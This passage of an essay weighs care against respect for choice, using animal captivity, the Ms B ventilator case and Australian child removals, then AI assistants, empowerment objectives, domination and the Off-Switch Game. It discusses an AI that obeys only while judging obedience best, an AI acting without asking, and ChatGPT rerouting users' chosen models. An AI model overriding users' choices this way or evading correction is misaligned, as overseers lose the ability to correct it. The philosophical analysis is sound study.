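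A 2026 study led by the Zoological Society of London (ZSL), which runs zoos, found much better results. It compared records of more than 3,000 zoo elephants from before and after 1992. Life expectancy had risen by up to 21% for females and 44% for males, and survival now matched or exceeded that of elephants in Amboseli, in another Kenyan population and in the timber industry, according to ZSL (2026). Species360's *ZIMS in Research* links the gains to changes such as larger enclosures, softer floors, better veterinary care and more natural social groups.

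In *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, Lewis criticises the study on behalf of Born Free, a charity that wants to phase out elephants in British zoos. He points out that the Kenyan figures include elephants killed by people, and that average life expectancy in zoos is still only 30 to 40 years. Infant survival also remains lower in zoos for African females and for Asian elephants of both sexes. The two sides are mostly describing the same facts. Zoo elephants now seem to live about as long as wild elephants do where people kill some of them, but probably not as long as wild elephants would if people left them alone.

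Elephants are unusual in this respect. A study of more than 50 mammal species found that most live longer in zoos, according to ScienceBlog's *Most mammals have a greater life expectancy in zoos*. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* (2023) reports that bottlenose dolphins, California sea lions, harbour seals and polar bears live 1.65 to 3.55 times as long in zoos as in the wild.

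An animal can live a long time in captivity and still live badly, and polar bears are a good example. In 2003 Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason compared carnivore species in captivity. The species that roam furthest in the wild paced the most in captivity and lost the most young. A typical polar bear enclosure was about a millionth the size of the smallest range a wild polar bear uses. The study did not include birds, but its result is a reason to worry about captive condors, which also travel very long distances in the wild.

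### Whether animals care about control

Captivity could be bad for an animal because the animal lacks space, company or things to do, which a good keeper might provide. It could also be bad because the animal has no control over what happens to it.

In 2005 Megan Owen and colleagues published a small test of the second possibility with two giant pandas at San Diego Zoo. The researchers sometimes kept the pandas in their exhibit enclosure and sometimes also let them go into an area away from visitors whenever they liked. When the pandas had this choice, their behaviour seemed less agitated and their urine contained less of the stress hormone cortisol.

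This doesn't prove that the choice itself helped. The second area gave the pandas more space and somewhere to hide, and either could have calmed them. Two pandas are also too few to say much about the species.

In an older experiment, reported in 1986, Susan Mineka and colleagues raised infant rhesus monkeys in small groups. Some groups could get food, water and treats by working levers and chains. Other groups received the same things at the same times, whatever they did. The monkeys with control grew up to be less afraid of a mechanical toy and to explore an unfamiliar playroom more. Both sets of monkeys had received the same things, so control must have made the difference.

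So control benefits animals even when it gets them nothing extra. But the monkeys got this benefit from a few levers in a laboratory, so the experiment doesn't show that an animal needs to live in the wild. A condor might get some of the same benefit from an aviary where it could choose its perch, its company and its mealtimes, though it couldn't fly 150 miles there.

### Three views of an animal's freedom

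The philosopher Alasdair Cochrane thinks captivity is wrong when it makes an animal suffer or deprives it of pleasure, but not in itself. In *Animal Rights Without Liberation* (2012) he defends strong rights for animals, including rights against suffering and being killed, but for most of them no right to be free. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An animal has an interest in something only if it makes the animal's life go better.
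2. Freedom makes a life better in itself only for someone who can form, revise and pursue her own idea of how to live.
3. Most animals can't do this, with the possible exception of some great apes, whales and dolphins.
4. So for most animals, freedom is valuable only for what it brings.

The monkeys don't refute Cochrane, since he can say that control benefited them by making them less afraid. On his view, catching AC-9 wronged the bird only through the fear of the capture and whatever frustration followed. If a condor were content in its aviary, nobody would owe it release for its own sake, and releasing it where hunters use lead bullets could be against its interests. If it spent its days frustrated because it couldn't soar, Cochrane would count that heavily against keeping it captive.

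Lori Gruen rejects the second premise. In *Ethics and Animals* (2011) and later work, she argues that an animal doesn't need a plan for its life to direct it. A wild animal decides where to go, what to eat and whom to spend time with, and these decisions matter to it. A keeper who makes these decisions for it fails to respect a life that belongs to the animal, and this can be wrong even if the animal is healthy and calm. Gruen also argues that captivity can violate an animal's dignity, for instance by putting it on show or making it look ridiculous.

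This is close to what Stallcup felt, but it doesn't support his conclusion. Gruen accepts that captivity is sometimes the best option left, as it is for many former laboratory chimpanzees that could not survive in the wild. She could say that AC-9 lost something important when he was caught, but that catching him was still better than leaving him to be poisoned. On that view, his keepers owed him as much choice as they could give him and a return to the wild as soon as it was safe. The zoos in the breeding programme did avoid one of the indignities by keeping their condors away from visitors.

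Cochrane and Gruen would disagree most clearly about a condor that was perfectly content in captivity. It is hard to see how its keepers have wronged such a bird if it never notices any loss. But few people would be satisfied if keepers made a frustrated condor content by sedating it every morning. Cochrane could object that sedation would also dull the bird's pleasures. He would have less to object to if a better drug left those intact, but Gruen could still say that the bird was no longer living its own life.

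Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka consider groups of animals as well as individuals. In *Zoopolis* (2011) they argue that people should treat communities of wild animals somewhat as they treat foreign countries:

1. Wild animals can generally look after themselves and mostly avoid people.
2. They live well by continuing to do so, in their own territory and in their own way.
3. Communities like this are entitled to their territory and to freedom from outside rule.
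4. Outsiders may help them, but only in ways that protect or restore their ability to run their own lives.

Under Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory, getting rid of lead ammunition would be more like stopping a factory from poisoning a river that flows into another country than like giving help. Catching the condors could count as evacuating a population from a disaster, which is acceptable if its members can go home. But more than thirty years of trapping, testing and feeding looks increasingly like foreign rule. Removing the lead would therefore take priority, so that the rest of the management could stop.

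The condor doesn't fit their first premise very well. By 1900 condors were living largely on dead cattle from ranches, so they depended on people long before anyone tried to save them. But they found the cattle themselves, and no one decided where they went. That kind of dependence is easier to reconcile with the theory than a life in which people keep catching the birds.

None of these views supports letting the species die out rather than catching the last birds. They differ about what the birds lost and what people owed them afterwards. Cochrane's view makes both depend on evidence about how condors feel in captivity. The other two give a reason to release condors even if captivity were pleasant.

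### Beings that plan their lives

Cochrane's argument protects most people's freedom as firmly as Gruen's does, because his third premise is false of them. Suppose a woman has decided to spend her retirement restoring a wooden boat and sailing it around Scotland. Someone locks her in a comfortable house with good food and pleasant company, and after a while she is content there. An equally content condor might have lost nothing, on Cochrane's account, but the woman has lost the chance to do what she had decided to do with her life. Having the boat restored for her would not make up for this, since she wanted to do it herself.

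Even temporary captivity can harm the woman more than it harms the condor. After 15 years in captivity, AC-9 went back to soaring over the same hills and looking for dead animals, much as he had before, but the woman might be too old to sail by the time she got out.

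## Respecting people's choices as well as their welfare

The woman who wanted to sail around Scotland could make two complaints about the man who locked her in the comfortable house. She could say that being locked in was bad for her, or that the decision was not his to make. If he proved that she was happier and safer there than she would have been on the boat, that would answer only the first complaint.

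### Care and respect

Darwall treats the first complaint as a matter of care and the second as a matter of respect. Respecting someone means accepting that, because she is a person, there are limits on what others may do to her, even for her benefit. When a toddler refuses broccoli, a caring parent takes the refusal only as evidence of how unpleasant the meal will be. Once the child is a competent adult, her refusal is itself a reason not to press her, whatever it shows about her welfare.

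Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, imagines a middle-aged woman visiting her parents, who press her to eat her broccoli. They have considered how much it matters to her to run her own life, and have concluded that she would still be better off eating it. Darwall thinks they would almost certainly be wrong about that, but that their main fault is working out what is best for her when the decision belongs to her.

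Respect also differs from minimising interference. Suppose that reading your friend's diary would shock another man into not reading his sister's. One person's privacy is violated either way, so counting violations gives you no reason to leave the diary alone. On Darwall's view, you must still leave it alone because your friend has a claim against you in particular. An AI that only tried to minimise interference might override one person to keep two others free.

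### A patient who refused a ventilator

In February 2001, bleeding in her spinal cord paralysed a British social worker from the neck down, and she could no longer breathe without a ventilator. That spring she began asking her hospital to switch it off. Two of its psychiatrists judged her competent to make this decision, then changed their minds. In August an independent psychiatrist found her competent. The hospital accepted his opinion, but its doctors still refused to turn off the ventilator.

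Ms B, the patient in the England and Wales High Court case *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), asked her doctors to turn off her ventilator. They offered instead to reduce the number of breaths it supplied over about three weeks, without increasing them again if she struggled. Her chance of learning to breathe unaided was probably no more than 1%, so she would almost certainly have died anyway, more slowly and perhaps in pain. She refused and went to court. The judge, Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, wrote that the plan appeared to have been designed to help the staff and not Ms B.

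Butler-Sloss praised the staff's "devotion" and thought it had made the decision harder for them, because they had kept Ms B alive for a year and had grown close to her. She nevertheless ruled that the hospital had treated Ms B unlawfully since August. She held that when a competent patient has the relevant information and refuses treatment, it is irrelevant whether the treatment would be in the patient's best interests. The court awarded Ms B £100, according to The Independent's *Miss B*. She moved to a hospital willing to do as she asked and died there the next month.

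One witness argued that Ms B could not give an informed refusal until she had tried rehabilitation in a spinal unit. He may well have been right that many patients come to value a life they had dreaded. In effect, he gave more weight to the approval she might give later than to her present refusal. Butler-Sloss replied that people often can't try a treatment before deciding about it, and that his rule would deny patients like her any right to refuse rehabilitation.

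Nobody can know whether living longer would have been good for Ms B. But suppose her doctors had known for certain that in two years she would be glad to be alive. If they had considered only her welfare, they would have kept the ventilator on, but respecting her choice would still have required them to turn it off. It is possible to care about someone's welfare and also respect their choice. Butler-Sloss upheld Ms B's right to refuse ventilation, and in the same judgment told her that she would have a lot to offer if she changed her mind.

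### If welfare already includes autonomy

A critic could say that this account of welfare is too narrow. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall assumes that living autonomously makes a person's life go better in at least one respect, whatever her attitude to autonomy. If so, treating Ms B against her will harmed her even if she would later have enjoyed her life. Perfect care would take that harm into account, and might have required the doctors to stop.

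Counting autonomy as part of welfare brings care and respect closer together, but other goods can still outweigh autonomy. If overruling someone's refusal of a treatment lowers her welfare by 6 units and the treatment raises it by 10, caring for her still means overruling her. If the critic gave autonomy so much weight that nothing could outweigh it, it would be worse for a woman to be bullied by her parents into eating broccoli than to catch a fatal disease, which is hard to believe.

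*Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll, 2012) shows that respecting people's choices differs from promoting their welfare even if autonomy is part of welfare. Bob and Carl both need a feeding tube, and both refuse it. Bob understands that the operation has small risks and large benefits. Carl is confused and believes in conspiracies about his doctor, so somebody else has to decide for him. That person might decide against the tube purely because Carl hates the idea so much that forcing it on him would do more harm than good. Carl's refusal would then settle the matter because it outweighs everything else, whereas Bob's settles it because his doctor is not entitled to weigh it against anything.

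The two refusals have the same result, but new facts affect them differently. If someone invents a gentler operation, the person deciding for Carl should think again, while Bob's doctor should only tell Bob about it. Groll also considers a doctor who treats Bob as though he were Carl. This doctor leaves Bob alone because she has calculated that letting him have his way is best for him. She is doing what Bob wants because he wants it, but she is not respecting him, since she would operate if she thought that was better for him.

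An AI that cared about people could resemble this doctor. For years it might do what people asked because it judged each time that obeying was best for them. Until it judged otherwise, they could not easily tell from its behaviour that it had never accepted their authority.

Groll's distinction does not prove that people have this authority. Someone who thinks only results matter could defend a rule of obeying competent patients by arguing that doctors who judge each case for themselves make too many mistakes. That defence would be weaker for an AI that was rarely wrong. Darwall's view doesn't depend on anyone's mistakes, but it means that some people will die for poor reasons. If Bob refuses surgery out of an exaggerated fear of it, his doctor may argue with him but may not operate.

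Bob's authority depends on his competence, so whoever judges competence has a great deal of power. Butler-Sloss warned doctors not to treat their strong disagreement with a decision as a sign that the patient could not decide. Competence is also a threshold. Bob's doctor knows far more about feeding tubes than he does, but that gives her no right to insert one. By the same standard, a superintelligence would not gain authority over people merely by being more intelligent. It would have a better case if an option were so far beyond human understanding that everyone was in Carl's position.

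### Australia's protection laws

For much of the twentieth century, Australian law treated Aboriginal people as if they could not make decisions for themselves. Officials called protectors could decide where Aboriginal people lived and worked and whom they married, and often controlled their wages. In Western Australia, a 1905 act made the chief protector the legal guardian of every Aboriginal child under 16, even if the child's parents were alive.

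Australian officials who took Aboriginal children from their families said they were acting for Aboriginal people's good. Until 1915, officials in New South Wales had to convince a magistrate that a child was neglected before they could remove the child. An amendment that year let the Aborigines Protection Board take any Aboriginal child if the board itself believed this would serve the child's "moral or physical welfare". Auber Neville, who ran Aboriginal affairs in Western Australia from 1915 to 1940, compared his work to surgery performed for a patient's good and probably against the patient's will.

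Neville also wanted people of mixed descent to marry into the white population, generation after generation, an aim that had little to do with anyone's welfare. At a conference of officials in 1937, he asked whether the country would have a million black people or absorb them and "eventually forget that there ever were any aborigines in Australia".

Unlike condors, the Aboriginal people under the New South Wales protection board could say what they thought of its care. In 1938 the Aboriginal activists Jack Patten and William Ferguson published a pamphlet demanding equal citizenship and the board's abolition. "Above all, we do not ask for your 'protection'," they wrote. Two years later the state replaced the board with another, which continued to remove Aboriginal children from their families.

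Parents objected too. At Christmas 1957 a family in South Australia sent their 13-month-old son, Bruce Trevorrow, to hospital in Adelaide with a stomach illness. About two weeks later officials placed him with a white foster family without telling his parents. His mother wrote to ask when he could come home, and an official replied that the doctors did not yet consider him fit to leave. He did not live with her again until he was ten. In 2007 a court awarded him A$525,000 in damages, in the first successful claim of its kind.

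The federal government set up a national inquiry into the removals in 1995. It heard from more than 500 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, as well as foster parents, churches, governments and former mission staff, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *About Bringing Them Home*. The inquiry estimated that officials forcibly removed between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children from 1910 to 1970, according to a commission guide to the findings. In the inquiry's report, the Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission's *Bringing them Home* (1997), a witness from Victoria described the time lost with a mother and brother as "stolen years that are worth more than any treasure".

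The report concluded that the removals involved "both systematic racial discrimination and genocide" (quoted in *In 1997 the Human Rights Commission Concluded it was Genocide*, 2025). Under international law, forcibly transferring a group's children to another group is genocide if the purpose is to destroy the group as such. The inquiry argued that officials could have had this purpose even if they also believed the children would benefit.

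Australians have argued ever since about how sincere that belief was. In 2000 the federal government told a parliamentary inquiry that the treatment of the children had been "essentially lawful and benign in intent". The writer Keith Windschuttle argued in 2009 that officials had mostly taken children who were neglected, destitute or orphaned. The historian Robert Manne, who defended much of the report, considered the absorption plans of the 1930s genocidal but thought the report was wrong to call the removals after the Second World War genocide.

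Windschuttle's account fits some removals, but it does not easily explain the 1915 amendment. The New South Wales board could already remove neglected children, and the amendment let it remove children without proving neglect. Neville's hopes for absorption are also hard to explain as concern for particular children. But the system employed many people over several decades, and plenty of its missionaries, nurses and foster parents probably sincerely wanted to help.

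Removals by officials who sincerely cared are stronger evidence against relying on care than removals by insincere officials, which show only what happens without it. James Isdell, a protector in Western Australia, wrote in 1909 that he would not hesitate to take a child of mixed descent from its Aboriginal mother, however frantic her grief, because such mothers soon forgot their children. If he believed this, he could care about the child and still see no reason to take the mother's distress seriously. A law that gave weight to her refusal would have protected her family from him whether he was lying or mistaken.

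Parents' authority over their children has limits. A baby cannot leave a father who beats it, so courts everywhere remove some children for their safety. But Australia's protection laws often let the state take Aboriginal children without proving neglect, which it generally had to prove before taking white children.

### How AI assistants treat users' choices

AI developers must decide how far an assistant should look after an adult who hasn't asked it to. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which calls for Claude to combine care with deference, describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. Under it, Claude should support a user who relies on it emotionally while showing that it cares about his having other people to turn to. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only himself, Claude should weigh his welfare against his autonomy and generally favour his autonomy.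 In Groll's terms, this gives the user's choice heavy weight without treating it as settling the matter.

OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on the user's authority, within limits that OpenAI and developers set. OpenAI's models may assume that users want to learn and to know the truth, so they may correct a mistake or suggest another course. But they should not set out to persuade the user or act on their own concerns without involving the user. Since October 2025, the Spec has also told models to support users' ties to other people and not to encourage emotional reliance on the assistant.

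In September 2025, OpenAI began moving sensitive or emotional ChatGPT messages from the model a user had chosen, often GPT-4o, to a version of GPT-5 that it considered safer. A month earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before his death had sued the company. Many users were paying for access to GPT-4o. They complained that ChatGPT switched models without telling them, sometimes over harmless messages, and that OpenAI was treating them like children.

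Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was answering if they asked. OpenAI kept the system. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that its caution had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems. He said OpenAI would relax some restrictions and "treat adult users like adults".

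OpenAI had good reason to worry, since a person in a crisis may be closer to Carl than to Bob. But the system treated many competent people the same way, at first without their knowledge. OpenAI could have displayed a notice and let adults switch back, though some of the people most at risk would then have switched back too.

The rules companies write don't show how their models behave. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models in *HumanAgencyBench* on six behaviours they thought would support people's ability to shape their own future. For each behaviour, an AI model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users. Another AI model marked the tested models' answers, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault.

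| Behaviour | What earned a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for missing information instead of guessing | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting a user's odd but harmless value | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false statement in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
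| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become, for example, the user's boyfriend | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models had the best results overall but the worst on avoiding value manipulation, averaging 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. In these tests, the user had to give up an ordinary benefit for something strange he cared about, such as palindromes. For example, he might prefer a job paying $45,054 to one paying $60,000 because the first number reads the same backwards. An answer scored low if it steered him towards the higher salary.

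The models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed roughly the opposite pattern. They did well where supporting the user mostly meant following instructions, and worst on deferring decisions and maintaining boundaries, which require an assistant to push back. They averaged 17.8% on deferring decisions, while Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%. An assistant that is good at pushing back for the user's sake may therefore be bad at accepting a harmless preference that it finds odd.

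It's debatable whether every high score shows respect. In the tests of deferring decisions, users asked the assistant to decide for them and gave reasons, such as stress. Handing over a decision is also a choice, and an assistant that refuses to decide is overruling it. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that people disagree about such cases and advise against trying to maximise the scores. When they asked 468 people to mark some of the answers, the people agreed with one another less than the AI marker agreed with their average mark.

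The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current assistants, but they do show that newer models are not always better on these measures. The Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Several of the newest models did better at asking clarifying questions, scoring between 62% and 81%, compared with under 10% for twelve of the older models.

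Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues argue in *Positive Alignment* (2026) that AI safety has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on mental illness. They want AI that helps people flourish, but warn that it could become paternalistic if it pushed everyone towards a narrow set of values in the name of kindness. They propose letting users decide what the system should aim at. One person could ask for an assistant that simply follows instructions, and another for one that holds him to his long-term goals.

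Laukkonen and colleagues call the second arrangement "consented guidance". It resembles asking a friend to stop you from ordering another drink. That works well if you know what you are agreeing to and can change your mind. But many people never change their settings, so whoever chooses the default would decide for them. It's also unclear what the assistant should do when someone asks in January for help saving money, then demands in March that it stop nagging him. If it stops, its guidance lasts only as long as he wants it, but if it continues, he may no longer be consenting.

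### Protecting options instead of welfare

Another proposal would have AI protect what people are able to do, so that it wouldn't have to judge what is good for them. This requires a measure of how many options a person has. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed one called empowerment, which is the most information that someone's actions can carry about her future state. In symbols,

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

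where *A* is her action and *S* is the state that follows. *I*(*A*; *S*) is the amount that someone who saw only the resulting state would learn about her action. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question in which both answers are equally likely. The maximum covers every way she might choose among her actions, so empowerment depends on the influence she could have, whether or not she uses it.

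Suppose an old man's building has four exits, which lead to the street, the garden, the car park and a river path. If he is equally likely to use any of them, seeing where he comes out gives an observer log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about which exit he chose. To protect him from cars and drowning, an AI then locks the doors to the car park and the river path. That leaves two exits, so his empowerment falls from 2 bits to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Exits count separately only if they lead to distinguishable places. If all four doors were open but two led to the same spot, his empowerment would be log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

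An AI that considered only his welfare might count the locks as an improvement, but one that tried to maximise his empowerment at that moment would count them as a loss of one bit. It wouldn't need to know whether he likes the river, and it might put up a handrail instead.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes how a robot could use this idea to help someone without working out what he wants. The robot tries to increase the information that the person's actions carry about later states, which may be many steps away, so it can act now to give him more influence later. Not having to predict what people want would be an advantage, because relatives and strangers do it badly.

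The trouble is that empowerment also counts options nobody wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, construct an example in which a person has three steps to reach one of four goals. A robot can give her one of two things:

- **A board of seven switches that do nothing useful.** At each step she can flip one of the seven or leave them alone, which gives her eight choices. Three steps allow 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different sequences, or 9 bits. She can't reach any of her goals.
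- **Real help.** She can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or never reach one. That makes 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. She is certain to reach whichever goal she wants.

A robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches. Adding more switches would make its preference even stronger.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid this by measuring power as the ability to reach goals. For each of a wide range of goals a person might have, the AI estimates how likely she would be to achieve it if she pursued it. It then squares each probability (2 is their suggested exponent), adds up the results and takes the logarithm to base 2. Squaring gives more weight to reliable options. If each of the old man's four doors opened only half the time, the sum would be 4 × 0.5² = 1, and his power would be 0 bits.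 If the AI sealed two doors and repaired the others so that they always opened, the sum would be 2 and his power would be 1 bit.

The useless switches no longer count, since flipping them achieves none of the goals on the list. But someone has to choose which goals to list. If they left out walking by the river, locking that door would not count as a loss to the old man, but if they included every possible state of the world, the position of each switch would be a goal again.

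Many goals also involve control over other people. A landlord with a key to his tenant's flat can achieve more of his possible goals, but the tenant can achieve fewer of hers. Heitzig and Potham's measure counts every goal equally, so the landlord's ability to frighten his tenant adds as much to his power as an equal ability to visit his grandchildren.

They deal with this by giving more weight to those with less power when combining different people's power. For two people with *I*₁ and *I*₂ bits, the simplest version of the total is −log₂(2^−*I*₁ + 2^−*I*₂). If the landlord and the tenant have 2 bits each, the total is 1. If the tenant falls to 1 bit, the total stays below 1 however powerful the landlord becomes. An AI that maximised this total would not give the landlord the key if that reduced the tenant's power by a whole bit. If it reduced her power by only a hundredth of a bit, a modest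 gain for him would justify it. The formula discourages domination but does not forbid it, whereas a tenant would normally say that the landlord has no right to come in at all.

Heitzig and Potham argue that an AI with this objective would have reasons to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They reach these conclusions by analysing simplified situations and have not yet tested them on a working system. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, do not claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective by itself.

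Protecting options can also conflict with respecting choices, because people sometimes want fewer options. A man who is trying to stop gambling may ask an assistant to block his access to betting sites, and a monk gives up most other ways of living when he takes his vows. Ms B wanted her ventilator turned off, which would end all her options. An AI that tried to maximise her options over the following years would have kept it on, as her doctors did. The AI could avoid this by treating her refusal as final, but then it would be respecting her authority to decide rather than maximising her options.

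## Who can correct the one who cares

Ms B's doctors were devoted to her, but they kept her on a ventilator against her will until a judge ruled that this was unlawful. She got her way because the judge could overrule them. A stronger party that cares a great deal and is usually right may still have nobody who can overrule it when it is wrong.

### The kindly master

Domination means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that power is used. Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, takes the idea from Roman writers, who held that even a kindly master dominated his slaves. His argument has four steps:

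1. A kindly master leaves his slave alone, so the slave can do as he likes.
2. The master could interfere whenever he wanted, and nothing would stop him.
3. The slave can therefore do as he likes only while the master is willing to let him.
4. Someone who acts only by another's permission is not free, even if he always gets it.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to having open doors in front of you. Pettit adds that you are not free if a doorkeeper could shut any of them whenever he chose, even if he never does.

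The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry supports this with the example of a slave who learns to read his master's moods and stay in favour, so the master interferes with him less each year. If freedom were only the absence of interference, the slave would be making himself freer by pleasing his master, which seems wrong.

Suppose the daughter has the legal power to move her father wherever she thinks best. She has never used it and doesn't expect to. He knows she has it, so he stops telling her when he falls.

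An obvious objection is that power does no harm while nobody uses it. *Freedom and Actual Interference* (Goldwater, 2020) describes Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer's view that the kindly master's slave is unfree because the master would probably interfere if the slave stopped being subservient. This view explains the father's loss, since he can no longer both admit to a fall and be sure of staying in his flat. But it makes that loss depend on how likely his daughter is to move him. If she certainly never would, her power harms him only through his mistaken fear of it.

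Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, replies that there are two separate reasons for concern. The first is the chance of interference, which matters more as it grows. The second is that an agent already has power over you, which remains a concern however unlikely the agent is to use it. If you merely might come under someone's power one day, only the first reason applies. Someone worried only about the chance of interference could be satisfied with a better master, but Pettit wants the master to have less power.

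This reply won't persuade someone who thinks that only results matter, because it assumes that being in another's power is bad in itself. But even that person should worry about unchecked power in practice, because the objection works only if the master is certain to stay kind and never make a serious mistake, and the slave cannot know that. Goldwater defends a third view, that slavery is itself a form of interference. A master's legal power restricts a slave he never touches, just as a prison wall confines a prisoner who sits still all day.

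Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, objects that Pettit's view makes domination inescapable, because your neighbours could always band together against you. Pettit answers that people who might one day combine are not yet an agent with power over you. They become such an agent when each knows the others would back him, as hostile customers in a racist café might. By this standard, many separate AI systems could jointly dominate people if each knew it could count on the others.

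Some philosophers argue that even a friendly superintelligence would leave people in the position of pets, well treated but dominated. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) questions whether this would be so bad. Many religious people believe that they live under the unchecked power of a perfectly good God, and they don't feel wronged by it. But they also believe that God cannot make mistakes or turn cruel, and nobody has grounds for believing that about an AI.

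Someone can have the power to interfere with another person without dominating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Pettit's example of Andrea, who hands Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he holds the key on her terms, and she can get it back by giving a day's notice. Similarly, an AI with great power over people would not dominate them if they could reliably take that power back.

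### Who corrects the people who look after animals

Animals cannot take power back from the people who manage them, so any correction has to come from people, mostly the carers themselves. The black robin's rescuers and the kākāpō's keepers each found a problem through their own records. The rescuers then stopped moving eggs, and the keepers decided to raise fewer chicks by hand. Such correction depends on carers who keep good records and are willing to act on them. Rhinos died at Tsavo even though the Kenya Wildlife Service had good records of the salty water there.

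Outsiders can sometimes force carers to change. The citizen-suit provision of the US Endangered Species Act lets any person sue to stop a violation, including one by a government agency, after giving 60 days' notice.

One of the most influential citizen suits concerned the palila, a finch-billed Hawaiian bird that lives only on the slopes of Mauna Kea and feeds mainly on the seeds of the māmane tree. The state of Hawaii kept wild sheep and goats on the mountain for hunters to shoot, and the animals ate the young trees. In 1978 the Sierra Club and other groups sued the state, naming the palila as the first plaintiff. They argued that destroying the bird's food supply harmed it, which the Act forbids. The court agreed and in 1979 ordered the state to remove the sheep and goats. The groups later went back to court over mouflon, another kind of sheep the state had brought in for hunters, and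 won again. Hunters who wanted to keep shooting the mouflon joined that case on the state's side.

The case established that damaging an animal's habitat could count as harming the animal, even if nobody touched it. The Supreme Court upheld a version of that rule in 1995, and federal agencies proposed to withdraw it in 2025. The palila has gained less. A court can order a state to remove sheep but has no staff to remove them itself, and sheep still grazed on the mountain decades after the first order. Droughts also damaged the trees, and the number of palila fell from several thousand in the early 2000s to fewer than a thousand by 2021.

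An appeals court wrote in 1988 that the palila "wings its way into federal court as a plaintiff in its own right". In 2004 the same court treated that line as a figure of speech and dismissed a suit brought in the name of the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises over the US Navy's use of sonar. It noted that nobody had challenged the palila's right to sue in the earlier case, and held that the Endangered Species Act lets only a "person" sue, which includes companies and governments but not animals.

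The people who sue must also show that they have been harmed themselves. In 1992 the Supreme Court rejected a wildlife group's case about American support for building projects abroad. One member of the group had visited the habitat of Nile crocodiles in Egypt, and another had visited that of elephants and leopards in Sri Lanka. Both hoped to return, but neither had definite plans, so the court held that the harm to them was not immediate enough to give them a right to sue, even if the projects endangered the animals.

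Some lawyers have tried to win rights for the animals directly. Two cases relied on habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention. In 2016 a judge in Argentina granted it to a chimpanzee called Cecilia, who moved from a zoo to a sanctuary in Brazil the next year. In 2022 New York's highest court refused it to Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, ruling by five votes to two that it protects only humans.

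Even in Cecilia's case, it was humans who decided that she was badly off, argued for her and ruled in her favour. People who speak for animals can also be mistaken. The National Audubon Society went to court to keep the last California condors in the wild, where they would probably have died. Both it and the government said they were acting for the condors, which had no way to tell the court who was right.

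Only humans can correct a conservationist, and humans are the stronger party. Their corrections have still done animals some good, because humans disagree with one another and no single group controls everything. The Sierra Club could sue Hawaii because it was independent of the state, and the judge was independent of both. People living under superintelligent AI might get similar protection if there were several AIs with different aims, some of which would defend human interests. They would get much less protection from a single AI, or from many copies that agreed with one another.

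### Why a confident carer stops asking

If people kept the ability to switch an AI off, they could have a form of correction that no animal has. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an AI would want to leave people that ability. Their AI's only goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, which bypasses the person, propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the AI off, or switch itself off.

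Suppose an AI that manages the father's affairs is considering exchanging his third-floor flat for one on the ground floor. It believes there is a 70% chance that the move would be worth +10 to him, because he would stop falling on the stairs, and a 30% chance that it would be worth −20, because he would lose the rooms he shared with his wife. If the AI is switched off, he stays where he is, which counts as 0.

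If the AI acts alone, the expected value to him is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it asks and he judges correctly, he accepts the move when it is good for him and refuses it when it is bad. The expected value is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the AI should ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this. They write the AI's incentive to ask as

Δ = E[*π*(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

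where *U* is the value of the action to the person, *π*(*U*) is the probability that he allows it, and E means the average over everything the AI thinks possible. The first term is the value of asking, and the second is the value of the better alternative, acting or switching off. In the father's case, Δ = 7 − 1 = 6. If the person always judges correctly, Δ is never negative. It is above zero whenever the AI thinks the action might be good and might be bad. The AI has no need of humility or obedience here, since it asks only because his answer is useful information.

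People make mistakes, however. Suppose the father gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever answer is right. A good move now goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so asking is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*

This is more than 1 as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so the AI should ask him even if he is wrong two times in five.

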